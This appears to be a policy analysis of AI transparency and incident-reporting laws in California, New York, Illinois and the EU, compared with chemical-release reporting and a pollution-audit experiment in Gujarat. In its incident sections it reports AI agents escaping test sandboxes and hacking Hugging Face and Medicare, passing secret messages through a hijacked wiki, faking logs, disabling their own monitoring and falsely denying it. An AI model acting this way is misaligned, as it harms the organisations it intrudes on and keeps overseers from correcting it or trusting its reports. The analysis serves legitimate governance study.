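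Anthropic's statement is longer and answers the twelve items in order. It discloses, for example, that the company collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler, a program that visits sites automatically, whereas OpenAI does not specify how it collects them. But neither company names any datasets, as the law firm Goodwin notes in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Goodwin expected other developers to copy these early examples, and Edelman's theory predicts that weak compliance becomes standard through such copying.

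Suppose a photographer wants to know whether a company trained a model on her pictures. OpenAI discloses that its datasets include "data that may be protected by copyright", but that was already clear and doesn't answer her question. Shen and colleagues call this a specification gap, because the information the law requires is not the kind needed to serve its purpose. The photographer needs what they call membership access, a way to submit a picture and find out whether it was in the training data. She can't find out by prompting the model either, because it may never reproduce a picture it learned from.

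Even if a disclosure tells outsiders nothing, preparing it might still be useful to the company, as when chief executives first saw their companies' total toxic releases. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* considers this possibility but doubts that Anthropic learned anything about its own data by writing such a "maximally vague" document.

xAI's challenge to AB 2013 had reached a federal appeals court by July 2026, when a free-speech institute at Columbia University filed a brief supporting transparency in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Sokhansanj noted early in the case that California had not yet enforced the law, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already complied. Their general statements weaken xAI's claim that the law forces companies to reveal trade secrets, but they also support its complaint that consumers get little from the law.

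### Training data in Europe

The EU asks for more detail than California, but many companies published nothing at first. Before enforcement began, Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries in the required form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that companies were waiting for someone else to publish first while nobody could yet fine them. They may also have been reluctant to admit that they all rely on much the same public data.

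Some summaries appeared just before the AI Office could begin enforcing the rules. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement could begin, although OpenAI had been building on that model since at least early February. The prospect of a fine seems to have prompted OpenAI to publish the summary when the legal duty alone had not.

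The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, then graded the summaries companies had published. It used a method by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), which scores a summary for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can use it to exercise rights such as copyright). The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most of the 38 summaries it had graded got a C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. The lab based its grades on the Act and the Commission's guidance, but they are its own judgement, not a legal finding.

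The form asks which websites a company's crawlers visited, but no company listed them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not give the version, so a publisher could not check whether that version included its site. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it did. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

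The group counted twenty models with no summary. The count leaves out models put on the market before August 2025, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives companies until August 2027 to publish summaries for those. The group found only one Chinese company, MiniMax, that had published a summary.

### The AI Office asks questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information soon after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission publicly confirmed them on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new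 AI powers* (2026).

Sources also disagree about how many companies received each kind of request. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies without training-data summaries had to supply them and explain how they complied with copyright rules. These companies had also stayed out of informal talks with the office. But a Commission spokesman gave Borak the figure of more than 30 for all the requests together, including those on safety. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said about ten companies received requests on safety and about twenty on copyright and training data. Her figures add up to roughly the spokesman's total, so the number of companies asked about missing summaries was probably closer to twenty.

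The safety requests covered outside evaluations, security and how companies monitor their models after release. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The office also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work, which could eventually make their results easier to compare.

The AI Office's requests are backed by the threat of fines under the AI Act, and they address two of the weaknesses in the first year's documents. Companies that published no summary learn that officials have noticed, and officials can ask about whatever a vague summary leaves out. New York City took more than two years to reach a similar point with its hiring audits. But the answers go to the AI Office, so the public will benefit only if companies then publish better summaries or the office announces what it found.

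### What developers disclose about internal use

The public knows least about the models that developers use inside their own companies. Large developers send California quarterly summaries of the risks from this internal use, but the summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how detailed they are or whether officials have acted on them.

The law does not specify what the summaries must contain, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out. They are mainly concerned with models that do sensitive work such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the systems that train other models. A faulty or compromised model in such a role could manipulate safety research or plant weaknesses in its successor. They propose that developers answer questions on four subjects:

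- **Capabilities:** how the model relates to those the company sells, how it scores on tests of AI research skills, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to models the public cannot use;
- **Use:** which tasks the model performs, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tried to make the model fool the monitors;
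- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it will do if it sees worrying behaviour.

Several of these answers would be numbers. If a developer reported that human experts had reviewed 90 per cent of the changes to its training process in one quarter and 40 per cent in the next, an official could see that oversight had fallen without understanding the model. California would then have figures closer to the pounds of chemicals reported each year in the Toxics Release Inventory, although companies would first have to agree on what counts as a change and as a review.

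The main objection is that the answers could help rivals. A sudden rise in the computing power a company reserves for internal models might reveal a new project and could push competitors to speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have companies publish only general summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They concede that the details may still embarrass a company in front of its regulator.

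Companies already disclose some of their internal use of AI when it makes good publicity. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI presented the model as its first that had been "instrumental in creating itself", and its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training. Anthropic has reported that its staff, who used Mythos Preview widely, estimated that the model made them four times as productive. Neither disclosure required the company to say how often the model made mistakes or how much of its work a person had checked.

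OpenAI's framework for SB 53 also covers internal use narrowly. It applies to models used only inside the company "in some cases", and then only to the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Other company rules may cover theft of an internal model or its misuse by an employee, but the framework contains little information about how OpenAI assesses those risks.

Outsiders have learned more from access to developers' systems than from paperwork. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A quarterly summary could have described those systems accurately without mentioning the vulnerabilities, because Anthropic did not yet know about them.

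### What readers have caught

The best argument for the published documents is that outsiders have already used them to find problems. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with its system card and found what it believed was a broken promise. It needed the framework to know what OpenAI had promised, and the system card to know how OpenAI justified the release. Charnock and colleagues argue more generally that each disclosure adds to a record that people can use to test later claims.

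The AI Accountability Lab found other gaps. OpenAI had published a training-data summary for the Luna version of GPT-5.6 but not for the Sol version. That may be lawful if Sol is built on Luna and does not differ significantly from it, but the question is now public. Google used a single document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models that turned out to differ in important ways. The Lab also noted that Anthropic's summary gave no information about which sites the company had crawled, although Reddit had sued it in 2025 for allegedly taking users' comments.

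In almost all these cases, the readers had something specific to check, such as a rule that applied at a stated risk level or a question that a company had left unanswered on a standard form. A framework that promises "appropriate safeguards" would give them much less. The readers are also specialists with time to spare, and they had to do a lot of manual searching to find some of the documents.

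Employees can check things that no outsider can, such as whether a test described in a system card took place. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) is a guide for laboratory staff to the Californian and European rules, including their protections as whistleblowers. Even a dull compliance document is useful to these readers because it shows them what their employer has promised the state.

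## Did the incident-reporting duties catch the AI incidents of 2026?

Under section 304 of the 1986 right-to-know Act, a plant must report a chemical release that exceeds a fixed quantity, even if it hurts nobody. American laws on AI incidents mostly require a report only after a death, an injury or a catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, California concluded that its law did not require a report. Developers told the European Commission about several of the year's incidents, but it is unclear which ones EU law required them to report.

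### Notice of a chemical release

Section 304 covers 355 extremely hazardous substances and more than 800 on a Superfund list, with some overlap, according to EPA's *Chapter 4. EPCRA Section 304* (2022). Each substance has a reportable quantity, which Congress set at one pound for the extremely hazardous ones until EPA chose another figure.

Suppose a tank leaks 300 pounds of ammonia, for which the reporting threshold is 100 pounds a day, and the gas drifts over the plant's fence. The plant must immediately contact the state commission and the emergency coordinator of the local planning committee, usually by telephone. EPA's *EPCRA Emergency Release Notifications* lists what the caller must give, including the name of the chemical, an estimate of the quantity, the time and duration of the leak, the known health risks, and precautions such as evacuation. The caller may leave out whatever the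 plant does not yet know. Within 30 days the plant must also send a written report, which residents can read, on how it contained the leak.

The plant does not have to decide how serious the leak is before it calls. It needs only a rough estimate of how much gas leaked and some idea of whether it could reach anyone off the site, because section 304 exempts releases that expose only people on the site.

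Congress later expanded who receives these notices. In January 2014, a storage tank in West Virginia leaked 11,000 gallons of industrial chemicals into the Elk River and spoiled the drinking water of about 300,000 people for more than two weeks. Since 2018, states have had to pass release notices on so that they reach the affected water suppliers.

### What counts as an AI incident

In July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The American state laws came later.

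All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it covers four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
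- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only one of the four events that a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count, and before reporting any other case, the developer must judge how much the risk has risen.

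The legislature could have written a broader reporting duty. The definition of an incident in SB 53's whistleblower protections includes tampering with model weights that damages property, but the bill's reporting duty covers property damage only when it is catastrophic.

A Californian developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the office's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

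New York and Illinois keep the 24-hour rule but shorten the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly adopted only the reasonable-belief test, which makes it harder for a company to delay its deadline by putting off a decision about whether an incident occurred.

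The EU's Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Act's definition, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, covers incidents that lead directly or indirectly to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
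- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets firmer deadlines for the companies that sign it. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

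| | Section 304 (chemicals) | SB 53 | New York and Illinois | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release above a fixed quantity that could reach people off site | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Serious harm; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | Immediately | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to people | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to people | 2 to 15 days |
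| Follow-up | Written report within 30 days | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report |
| What the public can read | The written report | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2028 (New York) and 2029 (Illinois) | No automatic publication |

### The Hugging Face break-in under SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safety filters and confined them to a test environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

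Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after this announcement. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

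The office's conclusion is easy to defend on three of the four events. OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and there is no report that this one did. The law sets the same condition for tampering with model weights. The break-in involved conduct named in the definition of catastrophic risk, because models that had evaded their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the known harm was far below the law's thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage.

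Deception is harder to rule out, because the law excludes it only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The exclusion is probably there because officials would gain little from an incident report each time a model did what a tester had asked. In April, for example, an Anthropic researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send back a message, and it did. But Mythos then went further than the challenge required and found a way to the wider internet, so even here it is hard to say where the elicited behaviour ended.

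OpenAI's agents do seem to have deceived the company. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident and found that agents had left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. The investigators published these findings in late August, more than two weeks after Snow testified.

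The deception would still have to demonstrate a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a phrase that SB 53 does not define. OpenAI's own description of the attack supports a broad reading, since it called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. The fact that the agents were seeking the answers to a test and did limited damage supports a narrow one. A court could reasonably decide either way, but the developer makes the first decision, and outsiders are unlikely to learn of an incident that it decides not to report.

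Some official descriptions of the bill had suggested a wider duty. On the California State Senate website, Senator Wiener's office gave "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" as examples of incidents that developers would have to report, without mentioning deaths or injuries. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's aim as tracking "severe or high-risk events". A reader of these summaries would have expected the reporting duty to cover the Hugging Face incident.

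The New York and Illinois laws share California's definition, so they would have given the same result. If the incident had been reportable and OpenAI had learned of it on 16 July, its report would have been due by 19 July under their 72-hour rule and by 31 July in California. The Code's five-day deadline would have expired on 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public.

### What the EU heard

A European Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

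In late July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered the working systems of other organisations. It found them by reviewing more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. SB 53 did not cover these incidents either, according to Mission Local. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it no reason to conduct a review like Anthropic's.

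The Code deals with this problem better than the state laws do. Its signatories must watch news reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents involving their models, and must give users and other outsiders a way to report them. California also lets the public submit reports, but its emergency office does not have to review them.

Lawyers disagree about whether companies had to report the July incidents to the EU. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Hardwareluxx reports that experts think the Act does not apply to these incidents because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

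Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* shows that the definition of a general-purpose AI model exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI disclosed that the attack involved several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. If Sol was already on the European market, its involvement would bring the incident within the Act. If the unreleased model had been the only one involved, OpenAI could have argued that it owed the AI Office no report.

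A Commission official took a broader view, telling Euronews that the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. This reading is sensible because the exemption does not extend to testing under real-world conditions, and agents inside another company's live systems are no longer in a laboratory. But no court has ruled on it, and it would not cover an unreleased model that deceived its developer without leaving the company's own network.

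The Act's focus on harm could exclude other incidents. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, producing roughly 18,000 posts in about two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and called it misalignment, meaning the agents had acted against their developer's intentions. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks before saying anything.

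OpenAI filed an incident report on the wiki with the Commission, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents had stolen nothing and nobody had shown measurable harm, so it is unclear which part of the definition applied or which deadline OpenAI had to meet. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

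Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take, and that the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI. If officials question the company about its remedies, the report will have been more than a formality. They would have plenty of detail to ask about, because the Code requires a report to cover the chain of events, the model's involvement, the root cause and the corrective action, while California's form requires only a short statement.

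OpenAI did not file a report on every incident. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had sent no formal report on another recently discovered incident, "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in touch with OpenAI. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Until the Commission or a court settles this, companies will largely decide what to report.

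### Telling the victims

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

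None of the American state laws would have required OpenAI to warn Australia. They direct reports to officials in the state that regulates the developer, and the 24-hour duty to alert another authority applies only when someone is at risk of death or serious injury. The chemical law, by contrast, requires a plant to notify the authorities for every area its release is likely to affect, because those authorities can close a road or shut off a water intake. An organisation whose systems a model has entered similarly needs to know quickly so that it can change its passwords and check what the model accessed.

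Data-protection law fills part of this gap. According to Mondaq, organisations in Britain and the EU have the same duty to report a breach of their personal data whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. But the breached organisation can report only what it has discovered. Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, while a victim with weaker security might never notice. The AI's developer may then be the only one who knows about the breach.

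### Voluntary disclosure

The public learned about these incidents from victims, outside researchers and the companies' own announcements. After confirming the wiki incident, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

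That is far more than was disclosed under the law, and the cases are useful. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

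The false denial is close to what SB 53 means by deception. An agent acted against its developer's monitoring and then misled the developer about it, during ordinary work rather than a test. OpenAI would have had to report the case to California if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first anonymised summary of these reports is not due until 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

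A company that discloses voluntarily also chooses when to do it and how much to reveal. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face attack but restricted them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode, thought the report was good but said it barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

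Other developers have disclosed even less. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models. Meta has since disclosed incidents too. The remaining developers may have had no incidents, may not have looked for any, or may have found some and kept quiet. New York City's hiring law left the public with the same uncertainty about employers that posted no audit.

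### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

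Bonta argues that this conduct is a public nuisance, a long-established legal wrong that covers activities endangering the community. He also alleges unfair and fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53.

Relying on the older laws has practical advantages. If the break-in was not a critical safety incident, OpenAI had no duty to report it to the state. Bonta could still have accused the company of making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or of breaking its own framework, but SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Under the older laws, he is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 allows this because its duties add to those under other laws.

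OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its work on a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He said the company had shared information with Bonta's office and would continue to. Bonta's office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, so the full extent of the problem was unknown.

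Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. He cites its October announcement that agents had disabled monitoring, and a later research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that publishing less is safer.

Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, warned in July that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities because they feared that reporting them would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. He thought policy should above all encourage rapid disclosure and cooperation on repairs (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*).

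Laseter's concern is a good reason not to punish companies for reporting, but a weaker reason to leave reporting voluntary, because companies gain the most from silence when their conduct looks bad. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had announced it, and confirmed the wiki incident after outsiders had found it. The Commission's approach is more promising because it requires reports but does not treat filing one as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A company can still face consequences for what it did, but the approach makes reporting an incident less risky than hiding it.

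### How wide should the definition be?

The best argument for a narrow definition, made by Bommasani and colleagues, is that trivial reports can bury important ones. Models often misbehave in small ways during tests. If a developer found a minor attempt to get around a restriction in one of every 1,000 runs, a review the size of Anthropic's would have produced 140 reports. An emergency office with few AI specialists would struggle to find the serious ones.

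But the same review found only three cases in which a model had entered another organisation's systems. OpenAI's 19 published cases, which include less serious misbehaviour, would not overwhelm an agency either. Both counts depend on how hard the companies looked, and they will grow as people use more agents. Even so, they suggest that California could require reports of break-ins without receiving thousands of them.

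Such a rule would resemble section 304, which makes a chemical release reportable when enough of it could reach people outside the facility. An AI incident could become reportable when a model enters a system that its developer has no permission to use. The developer would not need to estimate catastrophic risk or wait to see whether anyone was hurt. This rule would have covered the incidents at Hugging Face and Medicare and the three that Anthropic found. It would probably have covered the wiki incident too, depending on whether the agents had permission to post there.

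The rule would miss agents that disabled monitoring inside their own company, since nothing went outside the company. To cover those cases, California would need to clarify when deception demonstrates a materially greater risk, or drop that condition and accept more reports. Dropping it could bring in many trivial cases, because a model that gives a false account of a failed coding task has also, in a sense, deceived its developer.

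Several people have called for stronger rules since July. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, now want California to strengthen SB 53. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. On 23 July, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports, risk management and independent audits. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day, citing the attack on Hugging Face as a reason. Their bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down certain powerful systems, and would allow federal officials to intervene in an emergency.

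A federal reporting duty could also change which reports the states receive, because California may accept an equally strict federal standard in place of its own. California defines a reportable incident so narrowly that a modest federal rule might qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois would also need the federal standard to require outside audits as rigorous as its own.

Governor Newsom's office responded to criticism by saying that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions that determine who has to report, so legislators would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident themselves. In New York, the new office can write a rule requiring developers to report more.

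## What would make AI disclosure harder to reduce to form-filling?

If laws defined reportable incidents more broadly, officials would learn about more failures, but developers could still fill their frameworks with promises of "appropriate" safeguards. Legislators and researchers have suggested several remedies, from common tests to better-staffed regulators. The remedy with the strongest evidence is to change who chooses and pays the auditors, which none of the American AI laws has done. When researchers and an Indian regulator tried this with polluting factories, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent and the factories polluted less.

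### Substitutes for pounds

Outsiders could use the Toxics Release Inventory because every plant reported in pounds. Catastrophic risk has no such unit, but developers could report some narrower quantities in a common form.

One option is for a regulator to require every developer to report a score on the same set of hacking tasks, instead of letting developers pick their own tests. Companies would want low scores on dangerous skills, and they could get them without lying. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each task on any one attempt. A company that allows one attempt will report about 20 per cent, while one that allows ten independent attempts will report about 89 per cent for the same model. The rule would therefore have to fix the number of attempts, the tools the model can use and whether the safety filters are on. Someone outside the companies would also have to keep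 the tasks secret and replace them as models improve, which is easier for an agency that can write rules, like New York's, than for a legislature.

Incident rates have the opposite problem, because a company gets a better figure by looking less. Anthropic found three break-ins when it reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs, or about two per 100,000. A company with identical models that reviewed only 14,000 runs would have roughly a 74 per cent chance of finding none. A company could also lower its rate by counting many trivial runs. A useful report would have to give the number of incidents, the number of runs reviewed and the kind of work involved.

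Charnock and colleagues propose reporting the share of computing that goes to internal models, which would show officials where a company's least visible work was growing. That share depends on what counts as internal. The Illinois General Assembly defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the purpose is mainly research or evaluation. Suppose 40 per cent of a company's computing goes to undeployed models, and one model accounts for 25 of those 40 percentage points. If the company sold access to that model to a single customer, the reported share would drop to 15 per cent even though nothing had changed inside the laboratory. But the company would then have to publish a transparency report on the model.

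Even figures in good units can produce misleading comparisons. In Massachusetts, plants that fell below the reporting threshold distorted rankings as well as trends. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, report that sorting plants into four groups by their reported releases could put them in the wrong group 45 per cent of the time. Someone would also need to check AI figures, which would probably be more useful for following one company over time and prompting questions than for ranking companies by safety.

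### Illinois's yearly audit

From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explain any deviations and recommend improvements (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

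This is a procedural audit, and the Act does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe. If a developer promises in its framework to get two outside evaluations before each release, the auditor can check that both took place. But if the developer promises only "appropriate" evaluation, the auditor can confirm little more than that the developer did what it considered appropriate.

The audit may even strengthen the incentive to write a vague framework. An auditor with access to internal records is much more likely than an outsider to notice a missed step, and the company must then publish the findings, with redactions. The state could counter this by requiring a minimum level of detail in the framework.

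Auditors will see far more than readers of a framework do. The text the state Senate passed entitles them to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may make them read these on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying, which protects secrets but makes it harder to document a finding. State officials get less than auditors, because the developer sends them the redacted report and may keep the redactions even when they ask for access.

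The law forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. An auditor can guess that a harsh report might lose it next year's contract.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat used a similar arrangement for polluting factories. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

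In practice, the audits were close to the ritual that Power had described. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator barely reviewed the reports because it thought they were inaccurate, and industry went to court to end the scheme because the regulator did not follow up on the reports.

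With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues changed the system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the average cost of an audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
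- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked some plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for airborne particles from their boilers, with 73 per cent just below it. The colleges found that 59 per cent of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

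Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so better firms alone don't explain the improvement. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Because reported pollution rose as actual pollution fell, anyone who looked only at the reports would have thought the reform had failed.

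Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not separate their effects experimentally. They argue that each change supports the others. For example, a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor known for leniency would still win business if plants could choose. The new system did not end misreporting. Auditors reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14 per cent in that range.

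AI audits will lack two things that helped in Gujarat. Auditors there measured something a second team could remeasure, and they compared it with a legal limit that the regulator enforced. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. An auditor in Illinois will mostly compare a company's records with a plan the company wrote.

Illinois could still copy much of the design. Its emergency management agency can already charge large developers for the cost of running the Act, so legislators could add auditors' fees to that charge and let the agency assign auditors at random. A second team could repeat a random sample of the checks, for instance by rerunning a safety test whose result the developer had published. The obstacle is that few organisations can audit frontier models, and random assignment achieves little when there are only two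 or three to choose from.

### California's two audit laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary system of AI auditing in California. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors whom the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. Developers that do may pay market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result.

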